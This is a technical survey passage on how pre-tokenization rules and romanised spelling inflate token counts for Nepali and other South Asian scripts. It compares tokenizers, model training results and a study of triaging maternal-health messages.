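Two years earlier, Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2024) had also observed, in *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models*, that pre-tokens limit what merging can achieve for Tamil, Sinhala and Hindi. But the algorithm they proposed, Grapheme Pair Encoding (GPE), changes the units from which merging starts. A grapheme is what a reader sees as one character, such as ने, a consonant with its vowel sign. GPE splits text into pre-tokens, splits each pre-token into graphemes and adds every distinct grapheme to the vocabulary. It then merges the most frequent pairs, as ordinary BPE does. The word नेपाली would start as three units, ने·पा·ली, instead of 18 bytes.

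Their own experiments suggest that the unit matters far less than the pre-tokenization rule. They trained tokenizers with 5,000 entries on 150,000 samples of Tamil text, splitting only at spaces. GPE compressed the Tamil test text by a factor of 4.36 and ordinary BPE by 4.32. When GPT-2's rule replaced the split at spaces, BPE compressed the text by a factor of at most 1.36. GPE also needs a suitable rule, because GPT-2's would separate न from its vowel sign before GPE could treat them as one unit.

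GPE guarantees that no token begins with a stray vowel sign, as long as the rule keeps graphemes whole. With the repaired rule alone, byte-level merges can still split a word in the middle of a syllable. Chaudhary found that 26 percent of the Nepali tokens from GPT-4o's tokenizer begin with a mark. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran trained no language model, so they could not test whether whole graphemes improve one. Researchers are still looking for ways to keep such characters whole. One later design, from *Separate Before You Compress* (2026), lets developers add rules for more scripts without changing the code.

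### Which scripts the rule affects

Computing the floor requires no training, so Regmi and colleagues could do it for 26 languages in FLORES-200. All 17 languages with abugidas had more pre-tokens under the letters-only rule than under the repaired one, from 1.47 times as many for Tibetan to 9.02 times for Thai. Languages written in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters had the same number under both. The ratio measures how much the repair lowers the floor, but the counts per 100 characters show that it is a poor guide to how badly a language fares under the letters-only rule.

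| Language | Ratio | Pre-tokens per 100 characters, letters-only | Pre-tokens per 100 characters, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 9.02 | 37.4 | 4.1 |
| Malayalam | 5.82 | 72.9 | 12.5 |
| Nepali | 4.09 | 68.3 | 16.7 |
| Hindi | 2.95 | 64.0 | 21.7 |
| Tibetan | 1.47 | 74.4 | 50.6 |

Thai has the highest ratio but the fewest pre-tokens under the letters-only rule. The ratio is high because Thai has no spaces between words, so the repaired rule leaves pre-tokens averaging about 24 characters. Few strings that long recur often enough to get their own token, so a real Thai tokenizer would save far less than ninefold. Tibetan has the lowest ratio because both rules split at the punctuation mark between its syllables.

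Arabic and Hebrew look almost unaffected, at 1.08 and 1.00, because modern prose in both languages omits most vowel marks. Scripture, poetry, dictionaries and textbooks for learners often include them. Regmi and colleagues restored the marks in one sentence of each language, and the ratio rose to 6.50 for the Arabic sentence and 6.14 for the Hebrew one. A developer who tests a tokenizer only on news text would miss this increase.

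### Two causes in the tokenizers people use

Regmi and colleagues also measured released tokenizers on the same Nepali sentences. The table leaves out mT5 and NLLB-200 because they drop some characters, which makes them appear more efficient than they are.

| Tokenizer | Word rule | Vocabulary | Tokens per Nepali word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | letters only | 50,257 | 10.97 |
| GPT-4 (cl100k) | letters only | 100,277 | 6.98 |
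| Qwen 2.5 | letters only | 151,665 | 6.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | marks allowed | 128,815 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3 | letters only | 128,256 | 3.76 |
| Mistral NeMo (Tekken) | marks allowed | 131,072 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 2 | not based on letters | 256,000 | 3.13 |
| Sarvam-1 | not based on letters | 68,096 | 2.66 |
| GPT-4o (o200k) | marks allowed | 200,019 | 2.32 |
| BLOOM | not based on letters | 250,680 | 1.72 |
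| Arkios | marks allowed | 65,536 | 1.69 |
| IndicBERTv2 | not based on letters | 250,000 | 1.58 |

Llama 3 also uses a letters-only rule, but averages 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the floor of 4.67, because its rule is looser than GPT-2's, according to Chaudhary. It allows one character that is neither a letter nor a digit before a run of letters, so a vowel sign can attach to the consonant after it. नेपाली then splits into four pre-tokens, न·ेप·ाल·ी, which puts the vowel signs in the wrong syllables. The source code of *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an open reimplementation of OpenAI's tokenizer software, has this same rule for GPT-4 and Llama 3, and a version for Qwen 2.5 and 3 that differs only in how it splits numbers. Chaudhary's figures imply a floor of about 3.2 tokens per Nepali word for Llama 3.

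GPT-4's tokenizer has almost the same floor but needs 6.98 tokens, so the rule explains only part of its count. Fertility is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{words}} = \frac{\text{pre-tokens}}{\text{words}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{pre-tokens}}$$

The number of tokens per word is the number of pre-tokens per word, set by the pre-tokenization rule, multiplied by the number of tokens per pre-token, set by the merges. For Llama 3 this is about 3.2 × 1.18. Most of its pre-tokens are already single tokens, so new merges could achieve little. For GPT-4 it is about 3.2 × 2.2, because its tokenizer also lacks merges for Nepali. DeepSeek-V3 allows marks inside words but lacks merges too, and at about 1.16 × 3.71 it needs more tokens than Llama 3. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Devanagari in the tokenizer's training text. They could not inspect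 that text, but their explanation fits their own finding that a repaired tokenizer half the size reached 1.97 tokens per word with 5 percent Nepali.

GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, addressed both causes. It cut a short greeting in OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) from 90 tokens to 31 in Hindi, from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, and from 27 to 24 in English. For Nepali, *Exploring the New Frontier of AI* (mrajguru, 2024), by a Microsoft employee, reports an average of 2,638 tokens per translated document with GPT-4's tokenizer and 878 with GPT-4o's, the same threefold drop as in the FLORES figures.

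OpenAI needed to change the rule to save this many tokens. Under GPT-4's rule, even unlimited Nepali merges could have saved at most about 54 percent of the tokens, and o200k saved 67 percent. OpenAI also doubled the vocabulary, so these counts can't show how much of the saving came from the rule change. In the Microsoft counts, Manipuri stayed at 6,715 tokens with both tokenizers, most likely because neither has any merges for its script.

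A tokenizer without a letter-based rule avoids the problem. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, Karthika, Brahma and colleagues (2025) trained BPE tokenizers for 17 Indian languages with SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer software, which has no such rule. The tokenizers averaged about 1.7 tokens per word with a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and 1.55 with 256,000.

### Whether the repair gives a better model

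Fewer tokens save money and space, but a model might learn equally well from fragmented text. To test this, Regmi and colleagues trained three models with 268 million parameters each on a mixture of Nepali and English. Two received 4 billion tokens each, one with the letters-only rule and the other with the repaired rule. Because the repaired rule fits more text into the same number of tokens, the third model received 6.36 billion tokens under the letters-only rule, enough to match the repaired-rule model in bytes of text. Lower bits per byte mean better prediction.

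| Word rule | Training tokens | Nepali bits per byte | English bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Repaired | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| Letters only, same bytes as repaired | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

At equal computation, the repair lowered Nepali bits per byte by 4.43 percent. English bits per byte also fell, by 1.84 percent, because the model processed more English text in the same number of tokens. When both models processed the same number of bytes, the one without the repair used 1.59 times as much computation. It did better on English, as expected, but was still 0.65 percent worse on Nepali.

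That last gap is 0.0026 bits per byte, and Regmi and colleagues trained each model only once. In Chaudhary's experiments with other small models, repeats of the same run with different random seeds differed by up to about 0.003, so the gap at equal bytes could be chance. The 0.0181 gap at equal computation is about seven times as large and much less likely to be chance. The cautious conclusion is that the repaired tokenizer gave at least as good a Nepali model for 37 percent less computation.

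Shrestha and Pradhan also found evidence of an advantage at equal bytes. They trained very small models (17 million parameters) on the same 400,000 Nepali documents, with up to three seeds for each tokenizer. The letters-only version scored 0.5124 bits per byte and the repaired version 0.4971, even though the longer sequences gave the letters-only model more than three times as many training steps.

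On practical tasks, however, the repaired model was not clearly better. Shrestha and Pradhan fine-tuned both models to find names in text, and the fragmented model scored higher, 0.765 against 0.736 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its lead was larger, 0.600 to 0.508, on names with words absent from the fine-tuning data. The fragmented model's extra training steps probably explain part of its lead, because the repaired model rose to 0.755 overall with 16 percent more steps. But it reached only 0.529 on names with unseen words, so splitting rare names into small pieces may itself help. The repaired model was slightly better at labelling parts of speech and sorting news by topic. Bits per byte alone is therefore not enough to show which tokenizer makes a model more reliable.

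### Repairing an existing model

Developers usually adapt a finished model to a new language by adding tokens and continuing training. This doesn't remove the floor if the model has a letters-only rule. Chaudhary examined ten released extensions of Llama and Qwen models, covering six scripts with combining marks, and all ten ended within 4 percent of their floors. However many merges are added to Llama 3 or Qwen 3, Nepali still needs at least about 2.2 times as many tokens as English.

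Changing only the rule doesn't help either, because the old merges still produce the old fragments. Qwen 3 stayed at 4.42 times the English count, and Llama 3 rose slightly, from 2.58 to 2.61. With the repaired rule and 32,000 new merges, both models fell to 1.01. Chaudhary also proved that these two changes leave the tokens of ordinary English text unchanged. But allowing all marks alters the pre-tokens of 61 of the 204 FLORES languages, so Chaudhary recommends allowing only Devanagari marks when Nepali is the target.

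The effect on the models was less favourable. Chaudhary continued training Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B on 1 GB each of Nepali and English, with three versions of each tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Nepali bits per byte, Llama | Nepali bits per byte, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.471 | 0.501 |
| 32,000 new tokens, letters-only rule | 0.483 | 0.561 |
| 32,000 new tokens, repaired rule | 0.509 | 0.570 |

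Both models predicted Nepali best with their original tokenizer, although it needed more than twice as many tokens as the repaired one on Llama and more than four times as many on Qwen. When the repaired version was trained for as many steps as the extension without the repair, it did slightly better than that extension on Qwen but still worse on Llama, and the original did better than either on both models. These results are compatible with those of Regmi and colleagues, who trained models from scratch, because an existing model has already learned to use its old fragments, while the new tokens started with rough initial values and were trained on little text. Chaudhary's experiments were too small to show whether more training would close the gap.

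### How many models still have the old rule

Regmi and colleagues checked the most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Of the 1,345 text-generation repositories they could classify, 63.3 percent had a letters-only rule, and these received 72.5 percent of the downloads. Many repositories are adaptations of the same few models, so the researchers also counted distinct tokenizers and found that 52.9 percent had the rule. Few developers are likely to have chosen the rule deliberately, because Hugging Face's software applies GPT-2's pattern by default in its byte-level tokenizers, and developers who adapt a model usually keep its tokenizer.

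The census measures how widespread the rule is, but the rule does no harm to a model that handles only English. Of the 78 repositories labelled with a language the rule affects, 67.9 percent had the rule, though repository owners don't apply these labels consistently. The count also excludes repositories that require permission to download and commercial models whose tokenizers are not public.

Some recent tokenizers keep letters and marks together, including the one in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) and the one in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Chaudhary found that Nepali took 4.42 times as many tokens as English with Qwen 3 and 2.20 times as many with Qwen 3.5, though Alibaba also enlarged the vocabulary between the two versions. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 still uses the letters-only rule.

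## Romanised Nepali and the cost of having no standard spelling

The faulty word rule doesn't affect Nepali typed in Latin letters, because its vowels are letters rather than combining marks, but common tokenizers still use 2 to 3.5 tokens per word. Many people write this way. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites a chatbot for sexual and reproductive health whose users typed 61.0 percent of their questions in romanised Nepali, 23.2 percent in Devanagari and 15.8 percent in English.

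### Why words in familiar letters still fragment

Every letter of a romanised word is in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer never has to break up a character. But most romanised words were too rare in its training text to get their own token, so the tokenizer builds them from merges it learned mainly from English. Those merges often cross the boundaries between the word's meaningful parts.

Rajapakse and Weerasinghe (2026), in *Script Sensitivity*, give examples from Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka. In "amma bath uyanawa" ("Mother is cooking rice"), the verb consists of the stem "uya" and the ending "nawa", but the tokenizer splits it into uy·an·awa, so the middle token contains one letter from the stem and one from the ending. It splits "gewamu" into ge·w·am·u. "Bath", the word for rice, stays whole only because English has a word with the same spelling, and the model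 has to infer from the context that the Sinhala meaning is intended.

Different spellings of a word also produce different tokens. People type the Hindi मैं ("I") as "main", "mai" or "mei", among other ways. The four-merge vocabulary built earlier from "rain", "pain" and "pin" cuts them as follows:

| Spelling | Merges that apply | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| main | i + n, then a + in | m·ain |
| mai | none | m·a·i |
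| mei | none | m·e·i |

The three sequences share only "m". A model has to learn from context that they are the same word, and it sees each spelling less often than it would see a single standard one. A full-sized vocabulary almost certainly has one token for "main", since the English word is common. That shortens the input but makes the token ambiguous. *Bollyrics* (2020), which describes a generator of romanised Hindi song lyrics, notes this problem.

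The number of possible spellings grows quickly with the length of a sentence. *Bollyrics* counts 64 ways to write "ye jaruri hai" ("it is necessary"), because six places in it each allow two options. If writers chose among the 64 at random, even a perfect model would need $\log_2 64 = 6$ more bits to predict the sentence than if the spelling were fixed. Real writers have habits, so the real increase is smaller, but fertility does not measure it. In a collection of Roman Urdu text messages, *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) found that most words had two spellings and some had as many as 20. Swapping "e" and "i" was the most common substitution.

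Software can reduce the variation by mapping all spellings of a word to one form before the tokenizer runs. *A Clustering Framework for Lexical Normalization of Roman Urdu* (2020) does this for spellings such as "zindagi", "zindagee", "zindagy", "zaindagee" and "zndagi", all meaning "life". Pant and colleagues cite a study in which similar normalisation improved sentiment classification of romanised Nepali reviews.

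### The same sentences under three conventions

To measure how much the spelling convention affects fertility, Pant and colleagues romanised 1,233 Nepali sentences from Devanagari in three ways. The first version used ITRANS, a scheme that gives each Devanagari letter a fixed Latin spelling and uses capitals to distinguish similar letters. The second put the ITRANS text in lower case. The third also dropped the "a" that ITRANS writes at the end of many words, since people normally write "Nepal" and not "nepala".

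| Convention | नेपाल ("Nepal") | पानी ("water") | पनि ("also") | टिन ("tin") | तीन ("three") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | nepAla | pAnI | pani | Tina | tIna |
| Lower case | nepala | pani | pani | tina | tina |
| Lower case, final "a" dropped | nepal | pani | pani | tin | tin |

The next table gives tokens per word. Its last column comes from a different text, the 1,000 reference answers that Pant and colleagues used to test models.

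| Tokenizer | ITRANS | Lower case | Lower case, final "a" dropped | Reference answers, lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2.49 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3 | 2.71 | 2.36 | 2.26 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.73 | 2.39 | 2.29 | 3.00 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 3.05 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 3.30 |

The tokenizers rank in the same order in every column. Gemma-2 has the lowest counts because it keeps more words whole. It encodes 30.9 percent of the lower-case words in the sentences as a single token, compared with 19.0 to 22.4 percent for the others. The reference answers have higher fertility because their words are longer. Per character, the counts for the two texts are almost identical.

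The spelling convention mattered about as much as the tokenizer. Using lower case alone reduced the count by 0.35 to 0.41 tokens per word, while the largest difference between tokenizers, from Gemma-2 to Mistral, was 0.51, and Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 differed by only 0.03. Lower case probably helps because capitals seldom occur in the middle of English words, so few merges contain them and "pAnI" is split where "pani" may not be. Dropping the final "a" reduced the count by another 3 to 4 percent. Two studies that spell Nepali differently can therefore report different fertilities for the same tokenizer.

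Lower case reduces the token count by discarding information. It merges 11 groups of Devanagari letters, including the short and long vowels that distinguish पनि ("also") from पानी ("water"). Both words become "pani" and get the same tokens, so only the surrounding words distinguish them. Only 3.8 percent of the distinct lower-case spellings stood for more than one ITRANS spelling, but these were common words and made up 13.8 percent of the text.

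Context helps with such words. *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages* (Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to restore the native script in 13 languages. The models that used the whole sentence did significantly better than an existing system that converts one word at a time. A writer can also avoid the ambiguity by typing "paani" for water, but this adds another spelling.

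### Whether Latin letters still save tokens

The tokenizers with figures for both scripts split romanised Nepali words into fewer tokens than Devanagari ones. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* reports 3.13 tokens per word for Gemma-2, 3.76 for Llama-3 and 6.57 for Qwen2.5 on the FLORES sentences in Devanagari. The corresponding figures for the romanised reference answers are 2.72, 2.94 and 3.00. The texts differ in subject and word length, which could account for much of the small gap for Gemma-2 but is unlikely to account for the twofold gap for Qwen2.5.

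*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares token counts for the same text in native script and Latin letters across 12 other South Asian languages. The text comes from the Dakshina dataset, which contains about 10,000 Wikipedia strings per language that native speakers retyped in Latin letters. The paper divides the tokens for the romanised version by the tokens for the original, so a value below 1 means that romanising saves tokens. Sarvam AI built the models Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B for Indian languages.

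| Tokenizer | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil | Urdu | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (cl100k) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Mistral NeMo | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o (o200k) | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With GPT-4's tokenizer, romanising saved at least 47 percent of the tokens in each of the 12 languages. With o200k, the saving disappears for most of them, though it is still 30 percent for Punjabi and Sinhala. This is almost entirely because o200k uses fewer tokens for the native scripts. The count for Hindi in Devanagari fell by about two thirds, while romanised Hindi in social media posts fell only from 1.77 to 1.61 tokens per word.

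Dakshina doesn't include Nepali, but Nepali and Hindi have nearly the same native-script premium, at 4.77 and 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.62 and 1.57 with o200k. Romanised Nepali therefore probably takes about as many tokens as Devanagari on models that use o200k.

The Sarvam tokenizers have many merges for the main Indian scripts and comparatively few for romanised words, so romanising text usually adds tokens. Urdu is an exception for Sarvam-1, which covers Arabic script poorly and uses 7.41 times as many tokens for native-script Urdu as for English.

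*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the same weakness in another tokenizer built for Indian languages. Romanising raised Hindi from 1.65 to 2.73 tokens per word and Tamil from 2.31 to 5.96. The romanised samples were in ITRANS, and if they kept its capitals, lower-case text would probably have shown a smaller increase.

Casual writing may need fewer tokens than Dakshina's encyclopedia text, because people mix in English words. Arimbur and colleagues also counted tokens for 13,732 posts in Hinglish (romanised Hindi mixed with English) and their English translations. With o200k, the Hinglish versions took 1.28 times as many tokens, partly because they had 8 percent more words. In separate collections of romanised posts, o200k used 2.14 tokens per word for Marathi and 1.45 for Hindi.

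Arabic shows a similar reversal between older and newer tokenizers, though the evidence is much more limited. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026) counted tokens for ten sentences in Moroccan Arabic, written in Arabic script and in Arabizi, the informal Latin spelling. Arabizi reduced the average sentence from 29.1 tokens to 16.5 with Mistral-7B but raised it from 11.3 to 13.2 with GPT-4.1, which uses o200k.

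Arabizi also uses digits for sounds that have no Latin letter, as in "ta3rif" ("definition"). OpenAI's pre-tokenization rules separate letters from digits, so this word is split into ta·3·rif and needs at least three tokens. Vowel signs in Devanagari create the same kind of minimum.

### A 312-fold gap in Sinhala

Rajapakse and Weerasinghe measured how well 24 open models predict Sinhala, using 500 short sentences written in both native script and Latin letters. Every model had higher perplexity on the romanised version, by a median factor of 312. Taken at face value, this would mean that the models almost completely fail on romanised Sinhala but handle the native script well.

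Most of that factor comes from the measure, since perplexity tends to be lower when text is cut into more tokens. Many tokenizers cut Sinhala script into fragments of characters, and the first byte or two of a character make the next easy to predict. The ranking of the models also suggests this, since Pythia-410M, one of the smallest, had the best native-script perplexity at 2.58, and Gemma-7B had the worst at 21.14.

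Comparing the total surprise for the same content removes the effect of the token count:

$$\frac{\text{bits for romanised text}}{\text{bits for native text}} = \frac{\text{romanised tokens}}{\text{native tokens}} \times \frac{\log_2(\text{romanised perplexity})}{\log_2(\text{native perplexity})}$$

For Mistral NeMo, perplexity was 2.82 in Sinhala script and 1,978 in Latin letters, a factor of about 700. On Dakshina, its tokenizer used 0.17 times as many tokens for romanised Sinhala as for native. The formula gives

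$$0.17 \times \frac{10.95}{1.50} \approx 1.24$$

so the romanised sentences took about 24 percent more bits. The same calculation for Qwen2-7B, with the token ratio measured on Qwen2.5, gives 22 percent. Both results are approximate because the token ratios come from Wikipedia text and the perplexities from social media and blogs. Some of the remaining difference must also come from unpredictable spelling, which makes text harder to predict even for a model that understands it.

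Rajapakse and Weerasinghe attribute the gap to the near-total absence of romanised Sinhala from the models' training data, not to fragmentation alone. It may well be rare there, but these two models needed almost as many bits for the same content in native script, so their low native-script perplexities are not evidence that they handle Sinhala well.

### Three models adapted to romanised Nepali

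Pant and colleagues tested whether the model with the lowest fertility learns romanised Nepali best. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on 9,000 instructions with answers, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The Nepali came from a translated instruction dataset, which they converted to lower-case ITRANS. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and tested it on another 1,000 examples.

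Before fine-tuning, the models mostly answered in English, but afterwards they answered in romanised Nepali. The table shows the average of three runs. The chrF++ score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely an answer's character sequences and words match those of a reference answer.

| Model | Tokens per word | chrF++ | Bits per byte | Weights outside the token table | Tokens in original training |
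|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.72 | 29.0 | 0.842 | 2.0 billion | 2 trillion |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.94 | 30.5 | 0.779 | 2.8 billion | up to 9 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.00 | 30.6 | 0.821 | 2.8 billion | 18 trillion |

Gemma's tokenizer split words the least, but Gemma scored lowest on both chrF++ and BLEU. It trailed by about 1.5 points on chrF++, and the gap remained when Pant and colleagues resampled the test examples, although Gemma's best run beat Qwen's worst. The evidence is stronger on BLEU, a stricter measure of matching word sequences, because every Gemma run scored below every run of the other two models.

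The last two columns give reasons for Gemma's result that have little to do with how it splits words. Gemma is smaller than the other models and was pretrained on less text. Its low fertility may have contributed indirectly, because it comes with a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, which needs a large table of weights. That table holds 22.6 percent of Gemma's weights, against 12.3 percent for Llama and 10.1 percent for Qwen. The models also shared a training recipe that was not tuned for any of them, and it may have suited some better than others.

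Because the three models differ in so many ways, Pant and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to choosing a model by its fertility, not as an estimate of fertility's effect. The range of fertility was also narrow, since Qwen used only 10 percent more tokens per word than Gemma. A model whose tokenizer used twice as many might well perform worse.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 0.726 bits per byte, 0.053 better than Llama-3.2-3B. Fragmentation cannot explain any of this difference, because both models split the test answers into exactly the same tokens. The difference is nearly as large as the 0.063 range among the three small models.

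None of these results measure the harm done by inconsistent spelling, because the conversion gave every Nepali word a single spelling. Models could do worse on the messages people type, where spelling varies.

### Blaming the tokenizer for Llama's failures

Seven months earlier, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, Rimal and Rimal (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen3-8B once each on examples from the same dataset. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave no response to six of ten sample questions. The researchers concluded that its tokenizer over-fragmented romanised Nepali and that Mistral's produced "more coherent subword units". They left measuring fertility to future work.

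The measurements by Pant and colleagues contradict this explanation. Mistral's tokenizer, which Rimal and Rimal praised for its coherent pieces, split the words in the romanised reference answers the most, using 3.30 tokens per word. Qwen3's used 3.00 and Llama's used 2.94.

Their evidence for coherence was Mistral's low loss at the start of training, but loss is an average per token, so finer splitting tends to lower it. The perplexities they report after fine-tuning have the same problem. Multiplying the bits per token by Pant and colleagues' fertilities gives a rough correction:

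| Model | Perplexity | Tokens per word | Bits per word | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 2.81 | 3.30 | 4.9 | 23.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 4.7 | 27.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.02 | 2.94 | 4.7 | 26.97 |

Mistral moves from first place to last, which agrees with its chrF++ score. The correction is approximate because the two studies romanised the text slightly differently. Llama and Qwen end up too close to rank, and their half-point difference in chrF++ is also within the variation Pant and colleagues saw between runs of the same model.

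Because Llama's perplexity fell the most, Rimal and Rimal also proposed that a model that starts out weaker has more room to adapt. But such gains depend heavily on how the baseline is measured. In the later study, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest chrF++ gain of four models when the untrained baseline used one prompt format, and the smallest when it used another.

The number of empty answers also depended on the prompt. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B returned 141 empty answers out of 1,000 with the prompt template used in training, but only 14 with the bare instruction. Llama-3.2-3B returned 4 and 9, respectively. Of the 141 empty answers, 128 were to instructions written in romanised Nepali, so the language probably contributed. But tokenization can't be the whole cause, since the smaller model uses the same tokenizer and nearly always answered.

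## Triage of health messages in India

The experiments with romanised Nepali gave every word one fixed spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on messages that people had typed on their phones, in a task where a mistake can delay medical care. The models were less accurate on romanised messages than on messages in native script. The paper attributes much of this "script gap" to spelling and tokenization, but its results give little support to the idea that the extra tokens in romanised messages cause the errors.

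### Sorting messages by urgency

The messages come from an Indian nonprofit for maternal health, which the paper does not name. Its medical staff answer WhatsApp questions from pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers. Triage means sorting such questions by urgency. A model reads one message and chooses one of three labels:

- "Emergency" is for messages that could plausibly describe a symptom needing urgent care.
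- "Non-emergency" is for concerns that clearly do not need it, such as diet or vaccination dates.
- "Insufficient information" is for messages too vague to judge.

The instructions list emergency symptoms and tell the model to choose "emergency" when it is unsure between that label and "insufficient information".

The dataset has 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used three more messages, for a total of 1,791 romanised, 1,042 in native script and 323 in English. Writers used Latin letters for 83 percent of the Hindi messages but about 40 percent of the Marathi and Nepali ones.

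Khullar and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-80B, DeepSeek-V3 and an Indian model from Sarvam AI. All are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may be different today.

### What weighted F1 measures

The paper scores models by weighted F1, which combines two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of the messages deserving a label that receive it. F1 is high only if both are high, and the weighted version averages the F1 of the three labels according to how common each label is:

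$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{weighted } F_1 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_{1,k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of messages that deserve label $k$, and $n$ is the number of all messages.

Weighted F1 treats dangerous and harmless mistakes alike. Suppose a test has 40 emergencies, 50 non-emergencies and 10 messages with insufficient information, and two models each make ten mistakes:

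| The ten mistakes | F1, emergency | F1, non-emergency | F1, insufficient information | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 100 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 91.1 |
| Emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 85.7 | 100 | 66.7 | 91.0 |

The scores are almost equal, although the second model missed a quarter of the emergencies and the first missed none.

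### How large the gap is

In the latest version of the paper, the leading models score 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones. The gap reaches 24 points for some combinations of model and language. The first version reported a gap of 5 to 12 points, and later papers, including the one by Pant and colleagues, still cite that range.

Romanisation most noticeably changes how models handle routine questions. They labelled 12.8 percent of non-emergencies in native script "insufficient information", but 25.2 percent of romanised ones. Khullar and colleagues illustrate this with two Hindi messages about vaccination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled बच्चों को टीका कब लगवाना चाहिए ("When should children be vaccinated?") "non-emergency". It labelled "Tika kb lgega isko" ("When will this one get the vaccine?") "insufficient information", although its explanation correctly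 described the message as a question about when a vaccination is due.

The second writer dropped vowels, typing "kb" for "kab" and "lgega" for "lagega". But the messages also differ in content, because the second doesn't say who "this one" is. That alone could make it vaguer to a model, so this pair can't show that the script made the difference.

These mistakes are less serious than missed emergencies because the service can reply with a question. In the first version, the five best models missed 6.5 percent of emergency messages in native script and 7.7 percent of romanised ones, a much smaller difference.

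That version also gives scores by language. The table averages them over the same five models.

| Language | Romanised messages | F1, native script | F1, romanised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 717 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 3.8 |
| Punjabi | 227 | 82.5 | 70.9 | 11.6 |
| Telugu | 383 | 79.6 | 65.5 | 14.1 |
| Nepali | 87 | 75.7 | 61.4 | 14.3 |
| Kannada | 211 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 16.8 |
| Marathi | 166 | 76.8 | 59.8 | 17.1 |

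With only 145 Hindi messages in native script, chance could easily move the score on them by three points, so the Hindi gap might not be real. The gaps for the other languages are probably too large to be due to chance.

Pooling all the messages gives a gap of about 9 points, which understates the problem for most of the languages. Hindi supplied 40 percent of the romanised messages but only 14 percent of the native-script ones, and the models handled romanised Hindi well, so Hindi narrows the pooled gap. The average of the six gaps in the table is about 13 points.

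### Whether the labels are right

The correct labels in the first version came mostly from language models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B voted on each message's label after reading the message and the medical expert's reply. These three were also among the models tested, and helping to set the labels may have raised their scores.

Khullar and colleagues checked the votes against labels that annotators with clinical backgrounds gave to 300 messages. The votes reached a weighted F1 of 89.8 and correctly identified 86.8 percent of the emergencies, but only 46.7 percent of the messages that the annotators considered too vague to judge.

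This weakness affects the most common error on romanised messages, the label "insufficient information". The voting models were given the expert's answer, which makes a message such as "Tika kb lgega isko" clear. The tested models were not, so some of their "insufficient information" labels may have been reasonable even though they were scored as wrong. If romanised messages are more often short and vague, this would make the script gap look larger than it is.

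### The same questions in both scripts

Different people wrote the romanised and native-script WhatsApp messages, so a gap in results could come from content as well as script. Khullar and colleagues therefore also used a parallel set, based on OpenAI's HealthBench collection of health conversations, in which each question appears in both scripts with the same meaning. The average gap between scripts was 5.4 points, which is good evidence that the script of a message affects its label.

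In one question, a patient who had colon surgery three days earlier has stomach pain and a fever. The correct label in this set is "emergent". When a model was given the question in romanised Hindi, its reasoning correctly identified the surgery, pain and fever, and noted that they could mean an infection. It then chose the weaker label "conditionally emergent" because the message did not specify how severe the symptoms were. Its reasoning on the other version of the question ended with "emergent".

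To find out how common this is, the researchers separated messages that a model had failed to understand from those it had understood but misclassified. Among the messages it was judged to have understood, a script gap of 3.8 points remained, so failures of comprehension can't account for the whole gap.

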